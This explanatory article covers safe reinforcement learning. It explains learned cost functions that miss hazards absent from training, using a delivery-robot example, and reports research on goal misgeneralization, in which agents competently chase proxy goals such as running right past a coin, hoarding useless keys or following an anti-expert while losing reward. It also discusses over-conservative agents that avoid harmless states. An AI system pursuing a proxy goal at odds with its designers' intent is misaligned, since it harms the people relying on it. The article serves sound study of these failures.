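# Hazards missing from training, wrongly generalized goals and lack of competence in reinforcement learning agents

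## What are the three failures, in one example?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program or robot that takes actions, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. An agent that behaved well in training may still do harm in a new setting, and the harm can have different causes. The agent may meet a hazard that its training never covered, skillfully pursue a goal that its designers did not intend, or pursue the right goal but lack the skill to achieve it. Each cause needs a different fix, so it matters which one caused the harm. A single delivery robot can illustrate all three, once a few basic terms are defined.

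### Policies, rewards and costs

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook based on a Stanford course, describes reinforcement learning as a cycle. The agent observes the state of its environment (for a robot, roughly where it is and what lies around it), takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. Its *policy*, today usually a neural network, is the rule it uses to pick an action based on what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over a whole run. Nobody shows the agent the correct action, so the reward is its only guide to what its designers want.

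That means a lot depends on the reward, and designers tend to write simple ones. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a driving agent whose reward depends only on travel time. A human driver given the same instruction would still obey traffic rules and avoid endangering passers-by out of common sense, but the agent has only the reward to go on. They suggest that most tasks have the form "do this task while not doing these other things", and the first half is usually much easier to write down than the second.

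One response is to give the second half a number of its own. A *cost function* assigns each state or action a figure for how unsafe it is. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, an agent incurs a cost when it hits a solid obstacle, breaks a speed limit or leaves the permitted region, and in some hazard zones the cost grows the further in it goes. *Constrained reinforcement learning* then looks for the policy that earns the most reward while keeping its expected cost under a budget:

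maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J_R(π) is its average total reward, J_C(π) is its average total cost, and d is the cost budget. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) report in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, that in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks, agents trained on reward without such a constraint earned high total reward while breaking the safety limits.

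However, a budget on expected (average) cost guarantees nothing about any single run, as Gao and colleagues point out. Suppose that driving over broken glass has a cost of 5 and the budget is 0.5. A policy that hits the glass in one of every ten runs meets the budget exactly, but still damages the robot in that run. Anwar and colleagues use a stricter version in which the budget is zero, so the policy may never enter a state that carries a cost.

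A common way to solve the constrained problem is to turn it into an unconstrained one. The training program subtracts λ × (J_C − d) from the reward, where J_C is the agent's cost and d is the budget, and raises the weight λ as long as the cost exceeds the budget. Unsafe behaviour then reduces the reward more and more until the agent stays within the budget.

### Learning the cost function

Someone still has to supply the cost function. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, cite the difficulty of engineering constraints by hand as a reason to infer them from demonstrations by an expert who already respects them. The result is a *learned cost function*. (Labels and other human feedback can serve as raw material too.)

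Anwar and colleagues explain the inference with a cartoon. Two bridges lead towards a goal, and the lower one is quicker. In the real world a lion sits on the lower bridge, but the simulator in which the agent trains has no lion. An agent that maximizes reward in the simulator learns to take the lower bridge and would be eaten in reality. The expert takes the upper bridge, which is a mistake judged by the stated reward alone, since the longer route earns less. But if the expert is competent, something must be wrong with the lower bridge, and a learner can conclude, without knowing about the lion, that it should avoid that bridge.

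The method does this in a loop. A neural network estimates which states and actions the expert's constraints allow. The program trains a policy to earn as much reward as it can under that estimate, then compares the policy's runs with the expert's. The evidence for a constraint is always a difference between what would have earned more reward and what the expert did, so where the policy goes and the expert does not, the program adjusts the network to rate those states as more likely to be forbidden. Then it trains the policy again.

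Researchers are now trying to make that logic safer to apply. Earlier methods often had to let an agent explore or use records from policies that might have broken the constraint. Zhang and colleagues use only safe demonstrations. They fit a model of how the system moves, use it to generate nearby behaviour that would have earned more reward than the expert's, and treat that behaviour as probably forbidden. In simulated robot control, the resulting constraints were more accurate than those from earlier methods that also learn from fixed data, and robots that used the new constraints were safer.

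### From one task to another

A learned cost function is of little use if it applies only to the demonstrations it was learned from. Engineers want to learn it in one task, the *source task*, and use it in another, the *target task*. Anwar and colleagues tried this with simulated robots. They learned a constraint from a legged robot called Ant, which had to stay out of one part of the space, and applied it to two other robots, a simple one that earned its reward by moving in a circle and a copy of Ant with two legs disabled. Both learned to respect the constraint and performed as well as an expert. Robots that used constraints from two comparison methods broke no rules but earned less reward than a robot that ignored the rules, apparently because those constraints forbade too much.

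The forbidden region in that experiment was the same in both tasks. Outside the laboratory, the target task usually differs from the source task in ways nobody planned. Such a difference between training and use is called *distribution shift*. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) allow for changes in what the agent observes, such as an object in an unfamiliar place, and changes in how the world responds to its actions. Small shifts can greatly reduce performance. Gao and colleagues report a test in which changes to the camera's viewpoint cut one robot policy's success rate from 95.3% to 16.8%. Designers also can't list every shift in advance. Gammelli and colleagues regard novel situations as inevitable for robots that work outside carefully arranged factories.

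### The delivery robot

In this example, a robot carries parcels inside a building. It gets a reward of +10 for reaching a parcel and −0.1 for each step, so it earns the most by arriving quickly. In the source task, experts drove it around broken glass, and from their routes it learned a cost function that gives a penalty of 5 for glass and 0 for everything else.

To keep the arithmetic simple, this example subtracts penalties directly from the reward, which amounts to fixing the weight λ at 1 and the budget at zero. This is cruder than real constrained reinforcement learning, because an agent will accept a fixed penalty whenever avoiding it would lower its score more. If glass lies on a 6-step route to the parcel, that route scores 10 − 0.6 − 5 = 4.4. A 10-step detour scores 10 − 1.0 = 9.0, so the robot goes around. If the detour were longer than 56 steps, crossing the glass would score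 higher, and the robot would cross it. A robot under a strict zero budget would take the detour however long it was. This difference doesn't affect the three cases below.

**Agent A** works in a building where acid has spilled on the floor. The source task contained no acid, so the learned cost function assigns acid a penalty of 0, the same as clean floor. The true penalty is 20, which the designers would have specified if they had thought of acid. The route through the acid takes 6 steps and the detour takes 10.

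| Route | Score by the learned objective | Score by the true objective |
|---|---|---|
| Through the acid, 6 steps | 10 − 0.6 − 0 = 9.4 | 10 − 0.6 − 20 = −10.6 |
| Detour, 10 steps | 10 − 1.0 − 0 = 9.0 | 10 − 1.0 − 0 = 9.0 |

A crosses the acid because its cost function has no penalty for acid. Without that penalty, the acid route comes out 0.4 better than the detour, but with the correct penalty of 20 it is 19.6 worse. Any penalty above 0.4 would have been enough to make A take the detour. More practice would not correct this fault in A's objective, because a better-trained robot with the same objective would cross the acid more reliably.

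**Agent B** trained in a building where the parcel was always beside a blue door, so going to the door earned the same +10 as going to the parcel. In the target task, the parcel is in another room. B steers around a patch of broken glass and stops at the blue door.

Both the reward and the cost function are correct here. The +10 is still at the parcel, and the glass still carries its penalty of 5. But B's policy does not use the reward when choosing actions. Training used the reward to shape the policy, and the resulting policy heads for blue doors. If the trip takes 10 steps, B scores −1.0 by both the learned objective and the true one, so it has done badly even by the standard it was trained on.

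Langosco and colleagues produced the same pattern in CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they then placed it at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still dodging obstacles competently. This failure is called goal misgeneralization. B learned the wrong goal, reaching the door instead of the parcel.

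**Agent C** heads for the parcel and its cost function marks the glass correctly, but it lacks the skill to handle wet floors. It trained on dry floors, and the target building has a wet one. C takes the correct route around the glass, but its wheels lose their grip as it turns and it slides into the glass. If it still reaches the parcel in 10 steps, it scores 10 − 1.0 − 5 = 4.0 under both the learned and true objectives, which both count the damage in full. The counterpart in CoinRun is an agent that dies or gets stuck, and so reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level.

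### Where the designers went wrong

A and C look much alike to a passer-by, since each is a robot sitting in something harmful, but their designers made different mistakes. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, separates specifying how a system should behave, which includes not omitting important constraints, from building a system that meets the specification. A fully meets its specification, but the specification omits a constraint. The specifications for B and C were adequate for the buildings they entered, but training failed to produce robots that met them.

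*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes a simpler division to Langosco and colleagues, based on whether the agent's target is valid and whether the agent is competent to reach it. B has an invalid target, while C lacks the competence to reach its target. A is harder to classify because the parcel is the right target and A reaches it without trouble. Whether A's mistake should count as goal misgeneralization depends on how broadly one defines "goal".

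The line between A and C is also less clear in practice than in the example, where the delivery robot's cost function marks only the glass. Gao and colleagues note that a robot can be inside its permitted area and yet moving too fast to stop before the edge. An expert who avoids glass will also avoid getting into that position. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that constraints inferred from demonstrations therefore tend to approximate the whole set of states from which the system can no longer avoid the hazard, not just the hazard itself. How far that set extends depends on how the robot moves. A robot half a metre from the glass may have room to stop on a dry floor but not on a wet one. A cost function learned on a dry floor would then draw its boundary too close to the glass for a wet one, and C's slide would be partly due to the objective.

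## Why does a learned cost function say nothing about a hazard it never met?

Agent A drove through acid because its learned cost function gave acid a penalty of 0. That 0 came from the way programs infer constraints from demonstrations, not from a designer's choice. The only evidence these programs have for penalizing a place is that the expert avoided it when going through it would have scored better. The source task contained no acid, so the demonstrations provided no such evidence about it. Acid is therefore a *blind spot* of the cost function, meaning a real hazard to which the function assigns a number without any evidence.

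### What a safe demonstration shows

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) sets out the logic very simply. In the paper, "cost" means the objective of the task, such as the length of the path, not a safety penalty. A "lower-cost" path therefore scores better on the task, but it is often the dangerous one.

Their program knows the task objective, how the robot moves, the limits on its controls, and where each task starts and ends. It does not know which places are unsafe. To find out, it goes through four steps:

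1. It divides the space into cells and marks every cell on the expert's route as safe.
2. It generates other routes between the same two points that the robot could physically follow and that would have scored better.
3. It marks each of those passed-up routes as unsafe somewhere along the way, by the same reasoning as with the lion on the bridge.
4. It searches for a map of safe and unsafe cells that fits all of this.

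If O(z) is 1 for an unsafe cell z and 0 for a safe one, the map has to satisfy two conditions:

for every expert route, the sum of O(z) over its cells = 0

for every passed-up route, the sum of O(z) over its cells ≥ 1

The second condition is much weaker because an expert's route shows that all its cells are safe, while a route the expert passed up shows only that at least one of its cells is unsafe, not which one. Chou and colleagues learn more from the passed-up routes by changing the expert's route one point at a time, so that each changed route has only one new cell that could be unsafe.

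The method depends on step 3, which holds only if the expert is good at the task. If an expert took a longer route out of habit, the method would infer a hazard that isn't there. Chou and colleagues tried to allow for this with human drivers in a simulator. They treated an alternative as certainly unsafe only if its cost (in their sense) was below 90% of the driver's. For closer alternatives, they used a probability of being unsafe that fell to zero as the two costs became equal. The resulting map was less accurate than in any of their other experiments.

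### A grid of 25 cells

A small example in the same paper shows how useful each kind of evidence is. The task is to take the shortest path from a start to a goal on a 5 × 5 grid, where a U-shaped group of cells is unsafe. Before any demonstration, each of the 25 cells could be safe or unsafe, so there are 2^25 candidate maps.

| Demonstrations seen | Maps left, using expert routes only | Maps left, adding passed-up routes |
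|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33,554,432 | 33,554,432 |
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The figure in the middle column depends only on the number of unvisited cells. After four demonstrations, the expert has visited 17 cells and left eight unvisited. Each of those eight could be safe or unsafe, which gives 2^8 = 256 possible maps. The shorter routes the expert passed up then show that six of the eight are unsafe. They don't settle the status of each of the other two, because every shorter route through one also goes through the other. At least one of the two must be unsafe, which leaves three possible maps that no further task on this grid could distinguish.

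Of the two kinds of evidence, only a visit can show that a cell is safe. A passed-up route can only increase the suspicion that its cells are unsafe, so a map that marks every unvisited cell as unsafe will always fit the data.

Suppose the grid had a 26th cell with acid on it, in a room that no demonstration entered and no shorter route crossed. The three maps would become six, because each could mark the new cell as safe or unsafe. After a thousand more demonstrations on the original 25 cells, half of the remaining maps would still mark it as safe and half as unsafe.

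### Only the rim of a hazard is certain

Even for hazards that the expert did avoid, Chou and colleagues prove a limit on what the method can establish. Let A be the unsafe region and Δx the farthest the robot can move in one step. Then:

states that the method can prove unsafe ⊆ {x in A : the distance from x to the edge of A is at most Δx}

The program can identify one state as the reason a route was passed up only if it already counts every other state on that route as safe. Those include the states just before and after it, which are at most one step away. A state deeper inside the hazard has no safe state within one step, so any route through it includes another unsafe state that could also explain why the route was passed up.

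For a round patch of glass 2 metres across and a robot that moves 20 centimetres per step, the program can prove at most that the outer 20 centimetres of the patch are unsafe. That leaves at least 64% of the patch unproven. If the robot moves continuously, the program can prove at most that the edge itself is unsafe. When the objective is path length, the program can prove little along a long straight side of a hazard, because no shorter route clips just one state there. A robot that can't manoeuvre much has fewer alternative routes, which also leaves less to learn from.

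This is less serious for the glass, because the robot can't reach the middle of the patch without crossing the ring, so a complete ring keeps it out. The acid has no ring, because the experts never encountered any acid and so never skirted its edge or passed up a shorter route to avoid it.

### Probabilities and human labels leave the same gap

Most later methods use probabilities instead of proof. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) assumes that the expert chooses at random among the permitted routes, with a probability that rises exponentially with a route's score. It then looks for the set of forbidden states that makes the demonstrations most probable. Anwar and colleagues describe the procedure as starting with nothing forbidden and repeatedly adding whichever state or action raises that probability most. It can never forbid a state or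 action that appears in a demonstration.

In the delivery robot's source building, for example, the short route over the glass scores 9.4 and the detour scores 9.0, before any penalty for glass. If nothing is forbidden and these are the only two routes, an expert takes the detour with probability 1/(1 + e^0.4), or about 0.40. The probability that ten demonstrations all take the detour is then roughly 1 in 9,200. If glass is forbidden, the detour is the only route left, so that probability is 1. The program forbids glass because doing so makes the data about 9,200 times more probable.

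The same calculation gives no evidence about whether acid is forbidden. No route in the source building crosses acid, so forbidding it removes no routes and leaves their probabilities unchanged. The ratio is therefore exactly 1, however many demonstrations there are.

Neural-network versions have the same gap, but it is harder to see. Anwar and colleagues' network learns only from differences between the expert's runs and those of the policy in training. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) accordingly describes the constraint as a classifier that separates the states the learned policy visits from those the expert visits. Neither set includes acid, so the network is never updated on it. Zhang and colleagues generate better-scoring alternatives that stay close to the demonstrations, so these can't include a spill that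 is missing from the data.

Human labels don't fill the hole either. In Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, an evaluator looks at segments of the agent's runs and labels a segment unsafe if any state in it is unsafe. The estimated probability that a given state and action are safe is then

p_safe = d_g / (d_g + d_b)

where d_g is how often the pair occurs in segments labelled safe and d_b is how often it occurs in segments labelled unsafe. The learned cost is 1 if p_safe is below one half and 0 otherwise. A pair with 30 occurrences in safe segments and 10 in unsafe ones gets 0.75, and so a cost of 0. A pair that never came up gets 0/0.

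Chirra and colleagues note that the estimate is undefined for states without feedback, and their analysis assumes that the feedback covers every state. Their safety guarantee, that a policy within budget on the learned cost is also within budget on the true cost, depends on that assumption. Because they also expect errors on unfamiliar states, they send the evaluator runs that contain enough states absent from earlier feedback. This fills gaps as the agent reaches new parts of the source task, but that task contains no acid, so the evaluator never sees a run with acid in it.

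### What number fills the gap?

A robot still has to act, so its cost function must return a value for acid even if it never encountered acid in training. If the cost function is a lookup table, it returns the initial value the programmer set. If the programmer filled the table with zeros, acid carries no penalty.

A neural network outputs a penalty for every input, including acid it never met in training. It uses the same weights for all inputs, so training on glass and clean floor also changes its output for acid. That output depends on the network's *inductive bias*, its built-in tendency to learn some functions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. If the acid happens to glisten like broken glass, the network may give it a high penalty, and the robot will go around it. That would be luck, and the network might not give a duller acid the same high penalty.

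In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight image and text datasets, then gave them inputs less and less like the training data. The outputs moved towards a constant, close to the best single guess possible without seeing the input. They attribute this to unfamiliar inputs producing weaker signals in the network's later layers, which leaves the output dominated by fixed terms that don't depend on the input and are themselves close to that best guess.

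If cost functions behave the same way, their default prediction for an unfamiliar hazard depends on the share of unsafe states in the training data. If 5% of the labelled states were unsafe, the best guess without other information would be a 5% chance of danger. That is far below the threshold of one half, so the cost function would classify the acid as safe. If half the states were unsafe, the guess would be at the threshold, and small chance variations in training would determine the classification.

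Applying this finding to cost functions is a guess, because Kang and colleagues did not test any. They limit their claim to high-dimensional inputs, such as images, and found exceptions, including inputs deliberately altered to fool the network. A cost function that receives only the robot's position could behave differently. If it has learned a straight boundary across a floor plan, it will extend that boundary indefinitely and classify places far from any demonstration as safe or unsafe.

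Kang and colleagues also show that engineers can choose the response a network falls back on when its inputs are unfamiliar. In one of their tasks, a network earned 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Guessing blindly among ten equally likely answers would average −3.5, so declining is the best response if the network gives the same one to every input. The network drifts toward declining as its inputs become stranger.

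### Safe unless shown unsafe, or the reverse

Most of the field treats a state as safe unless something shows otherwise. According to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the usual goal is to find the minimum set of constraints that best explains the expert's behaviour. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one way to enforce this, a penalty that grows with the number of constraints. Anwar and colleagues add a term to the training objective that pushes the network towards outputting "allowed".

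The program prefers smaller constraint sets because otherwise it could explain any demonstration by forbidding everything else. But this preference also makes it leave out a constraint against acid, which would enlarge the set without making the demonstrations more probable.

The opposite default is to treat everything as unsafe until an expert has shown it to be safe. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) discusses one such method, by David Lindner and colleagues, which restricts the agent to mixtures of the safe behaviour it has seen. An advantage of the method is that it doesn't require knowing what reward the expert was after. But the agent can do little except replay the demonstrations, and it may do very badly on a new task. Avoiding harmless states or actions because nobody showed them to be safe is called *over-conservatism*.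 On the 5 × 5 grid, the cautious default would forbid 18 of the 25 cells after the first demonstration.

A carpet makes the trade-off plain. Suppose the target building has both acid and carpet, and the source building had neither. With the permissive default, the robot drives over both. With the cautious default it avoids both, and if the only way to the parcel is across the carpet, it never delivers. The cost function has exactly the same evidence about acid as about carpet, namely none, so a uniform default that is right about one must be wrong about the other. (If the robot's sensors can't tell acid from water, even demonstrations with acid in them may not help.)

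Getting both right requires information from outside the demonstrations. Without it, the accurate answer is "unknown", and some methods try to preserve that uncertainty. Inverse reward design, for example, treats a written reward as evidence about the settings its designers had in mind and leaves the rest uncertain.

### More tasks fix the false alarms

Methods that weren't designed to be cautious can also become over-conservative. Kim and colleagues describe constraint learning as a game between two players. One trains a policy to earn reward under the current constraint, and the other picks the constraint that penalizes the policy most relative to the expert. Training commonly gives the policy a bonus for behaving randomly, so it visits every reachable state at least occasionally, while the expert visits only a few. The second player can then do well by forbidding everything the expert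 didn't do, whether or not it was dangerous.

Their remedy is to use demonstrations from many tasks that share the same hazards. Each task has its own reward, so the experts go to different places, and between them they clear much more of the space. The constraint player now looks for a single constraint c that makes the following sum as large as possible:

sum over tasks k of [J_C(π_k) − J_C(expert_k)]

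Here J_C is the average total cost measured by c, π_k is the policy for task k, and expert_k is the expert for that task.

Kim and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze whose walls the robot could pass through at a cost of 1 per step. Each of the ten tasks ran from the left side of the maze to a cell in the right-hand column. A network that learned from one task inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten separate constraints and combining them by average or maximum also failed. A single network that learned from all ten tasks together approximately recovered the real walls, and the resulting policies matched the experts in reward and safety.

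This works well against false alarms, at least in one maze, but it doesn't help with the acid. If no task contains acid, no policy or expert ever touches it, so acid adds zero to every term of the sum, however many tasks there are. Kim and colleagues make the general point that when two constraints differ only on states the expert never visits, it isn't clear how to choose between them.

Their guarantees have the same limit. Identifying the true constraint completely would require as many distinct expert policies as there are pairs of state and action, which is 200 for a 25-cell grid with eight moves from each cell. They consider this too demanding and prove a weaker result. If the tasks are drawn at random from one distribution, and the hazards and the way the robot moves stay the same, enough tasks will yield a constraint that works well on average for new tasks from that distribution.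 Halving the error takes about four times as many tasks.

A building with acid falls outside a distribution of buildings without acid. Even if one building in a thousand had acid, a sample of ten buildings would miss it 99% of the time and a sample of a hundred about 90% of the time. Failing to penalize acid would barely affect a guarantee about the average, because so few buildings would have it.

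Adding tasks might even remove some accidental protection. A constraint that forbids everything the expert didn't do will keep the robot off acid, but only because the expert never crossed it. As more experts cross more kinds of floor, a network may come to treat unfamiliar floor, including acid, as harmless. Kim and colleagues did not test for this.

### What transfer experiments test

Learned cost functions often still work in a new setting. The experiments that show this change the robot, its reward or the objects around it, but keep the kind of hazard the same.

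In the experiment by Anwar and colleagues, the forbidden region for all three robots was every position with x below −3. In *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023) repeated the same transfers with ten random seeds instead of five. Their method did slightly better than the original method and much better than two others.

Chirra and colleagues changed the body more drastically. They learned a cost function while training a simple robot, Point, then used it without further feedback to train another, Doggo, from scratch on the same tasks. On a task with a boundary, Doggo earned a reward of 2.00 and broke the rule in 0.18% of steps with the transferred cost function, compared with 2.69 and 0.63% with the true one. On a task with obstacles and a cost budget of 40, it earned 1.20 at a cost of 37.31 with the transferred function,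 compared with 1.45 at a cost of 40.86 with the true one. The transferred function seems to have made Doggo somewhat more cautious, but these are averages over three runs, and the differences on the obstacle task are within the noise. A script with access to the true costs supplied the feedback, so the experiment also leaves out human error.

Jang, Song and Park (2023) tested whether a learned constraint would work with new objects in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*. A robot had to carry an object on a tray without letting it tilt more than 15 degrees. Their method splits the expert's overall reward into a part for the task and a remainder, which it treats as the constraint. They learned the constraint from 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object and tested it in 6,000 simulated environments with three types of object. The robot succeeded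 in up to 89.1% of trials. Anwar and colleagues' method did much worse with new objects, apparently because its constraint still contained parts of the original task. Jang and colleagues also showed that a real robot arm could apply the constraint to a T-shaped object after demonstrations with a bar.

A more recent study, *ILCL* (2025), learns constraints from demonstrations that obey rules about time. It transfers these constraints to new, randomly generated environments, trains a new policy in each, and counts how many of 1,000 runs break the same rule the demonstrations obeyed.

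| Experiment | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Anwar and colleagues | The robot's body, and in one case its reward | No positions with x below −3 |
| Baert and colleagues | The same changes | The same region |
| Chirra and colleagues | The robot's body | The boundary or the kinds of obstacle |
| Jang and colleagues | The object, and where it starts and ends | No tilt above 15 degrees |
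| *ILCL* | The layout of the environment | The rule about time |

These results show that a program can separate a rule from the body and the task in which it learned the rule. This isn't automatic, since earlier methods had trouble with new objects. But the transfers worked partly because of the inputs people chose. For the transfer to Point, Anwar and colleagues gave the cost function only the robot's position. Chirra and colleagues removed the robot's own speed and acceleration and kept the sensor readings for goals, boundaries and obstacles. In both cases, the cost function's inputs represented the hazard in the same way before and after the transfer.

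Chou and colleagues learned, from a single demonstration, the exact ground slope beyond which a wheeled robot would slip. Because the limit is about slope and not about particular places, the robot could apply it to a hill it had never seen. But the limit would not protect the robot on ice, where it can slip on gentle slopes too.

The choice of inputs also matters because a constraint learned from raw states depends on how the source robot moves, as in the wet floor example. To address this, *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* suggests collecting demonstrations from systems that move in different ways, learning a constraint from each, and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid. That could remove what is specific to each robot and leave the hazard itself, but it cannot add a hazard that is missing from all the constraints.

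None of the five experiments in the table puts a new kind of hazard into the target task, and it is unclear whether anyone has published one that does. Baert and colleagues complain that the standard benchmarks use rather simple constraints, often just forbidden locations, and ask for more complex ones. More complex constraints would be harder to learn, but they would test a blind spot only if the target task also contained a hazard that the source task lacked.

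Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty. They could learn a cost function in buildings with broken glass, use it in buildings that also have acid and carpet, and score the robot by a true cost function that penalizes glass and acid but not carpet. Without the carpet, a robot that refused to touch anything new would get a perfect safety score. On the argument above, a robot with a permissive cost function should cross both the acid and the carpet, while one with a cautious cost function should avoid both. If a robot avoided the acid but crossed the carpet, the explanation would be either a lucky resemblance to something in the demonstrations or knowledge that the demonstrations did not supply.

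## How does a wrongly generalized goal differ from a lack of competence?

In the delivery example, B drove skillfully to a blue door instead of the parcel, while C headed for the parcel but skidded into broken glass. Telling such cases apart in general requires a definition of competent behaviour. Researchers use two, which agree on most but not all cases.

### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by behaviour alone. A policy shows it if the policy earns little reward in the new environment and its behaviour there looks more like the pursuit of some goal than like a routine with no goal behind it. To make the second condition precise, they compare two explanations of the behaviour. It could come from an *agent*, which picks actions that serve a goal, or from a *device*, a fixed rule that turns observations into actions and that nobody has optimized for anything.

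Write τ for the record of a run. The two explanations give it these probabilities:

p_agt(τ) = sum over goals R of p(τ | R) × η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = sum over devices d of p(τ | d) × η_dev(d)

Here p(τ | R) is the probability of the run if the policy were pursuing goal R, and η_agt(R) is how plausible that goal was beforehand. The second line is the same calculation for devices. Each sum is a *mixture*, an average over every goal or every device under consideration. Goal misgeneralization requires low reward and, on average over runs, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

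Suppose that B could be heading for any of 100 places, all equally plausible, and that a goal-directed robot takes the right step 90% of the time. If the blue door is the goal, ten correct steps to it have a probability of 0.9^10, or about 0.35. The agent mixture therefore gives this run a probability of at least 0.35/100 = 0.0035. If the only device considered moves at random in one of four directions, the same run has a probability of (1/4)^10, about one in a million. The run is therefore at least 3,600 or so times more probable under the goal-directed explanation, even without guessing in advance that the door was the goal. A robot that fetched the parcel would also count as goal-directed by this comparison, which is why the definition also requires low reward.

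Langosco and colleagues checked the formula on a 20 × 20 grid. A smaller value of −log p means that the explanation fits better.

| Behaviour | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability that it is goal-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random unless it meets a memorized path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
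| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The formula correctly identifies the wandering policy as the one without a goal. But the researchers scripted these runs to be clear cases, and a trained network may act purposefully in some places and randomly in others. They also acknowledge that sensible starting weights for the possible goals are hard to choose, and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

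*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) also requires that the agent be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, while its behaviour achieves some other goal. An agent is capable of a task if tuning it to do the task would be quick compared with training it from scratch. The paper's example is a program that books flights by weighing price, number of stops and whether a flight is at night. Changing one weight would make it choose the most expensive flight, so it is capable of that, but it isn't capable of minimizing daytime flights because it has no input that would let it count them.

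The two definitions come apart when an agent pursues the wrong goal and couldn't have achieved the right one anyway. Say the parcel is at the top of a staircase, and B, which has wheels, goes to the blue door as usual. Langosco and colleagues' definition makes this goal misgeneralization, because B earns little and clearly heads for something. On Shah and colleagues' definition it is a capability failure, because no quick tuning would get B up the stairs. The stricter version seems more useful to an engineer, since correcting B's goal would not get this parcel delivered. Its weak point is the word "quickly", which has no number attached, and Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional. (Whether either definition also covers a blind spot depends on which objective counts as the intended one.)

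### Agents that learned the wrong goal

A small change in training can change the goal an agent learns. In CoinRun, the game in which agents ran past a displaced coin, Langosco and colleagues varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. When just 2% of levels had one, the agent went for the coin far more reliably, and more randomization helped further.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins throughout the level. The agent that had only found the coin at the end during training scored about the same when the researchers made the coin invisible, so it apparently picked up coins only by bumping into them. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin slightly less often than it would have if it had ignored the coin, so the coin may have influenced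 that agent slightly.

If the agent isn't pursuing the coin, its goal could be to go right or to reach the wall at the end of the level, since either would explain its behaviour. To distinguish between the two, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent went through it every time it got there (n = 114), which fits "go right". Their training method also uses a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different wrong goals, even though they were trained together on the same reward.

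A proxy goal can also be based on appearance. In one maze task, the training reward was a yellow diagonal line. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to choose between colour and shape. When the red line did not block the way to the gem, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). The training reward fitted "yellow thing" and "diagonal line" equally well, so choosing the gem counts as a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to seek the line.

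In a third environment, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. It sometimes tried to reach the pictures of keys in its on-screen inventory.

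In Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld, the agent itself causes the change that exposes its wrong goal. The world is a 14 × 14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. An apple earns 1 point, and colliding with a monster costs 1 point unless the agent has a shield. With a shield, the collision uses up the shield and destroys the monster. In 25-step training episodes, monsters are almost always present, so collecting shields is nearly always useful. In 200-step test episodes, the agent often destroys every monster and has no more use for shields. An agent trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting them anyway and ate fewer apples than one trained on 200-step episodes. Training on 100-step episodes was enough to fix this. These results average eight training runs per episode length, with 100 test episodes each.

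The 25-step agent did not ignore apples completely. Shah and colleagues place its goal somewhere between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters", so goals can generalize wrongly to different degrees.

### Following the wrong leader, or getting stuck

Shah and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of the two failures by testing a single agent in two ways. The agent moves through a simulated 3D world full of obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes every episode. It gains reward for a correct sphere and loses reward for an incorrect one. In training, a partner that knew the order was sometimes present, and the agent learned to follow the partner.

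In one test, the researchers replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent competently followed the anti-expert around the obstacles, kept losing reward, and ended with far less than a policy that moves at random. It could have detected the mistake from the reward it had just received, which is part of its observations. In the other test, the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent.

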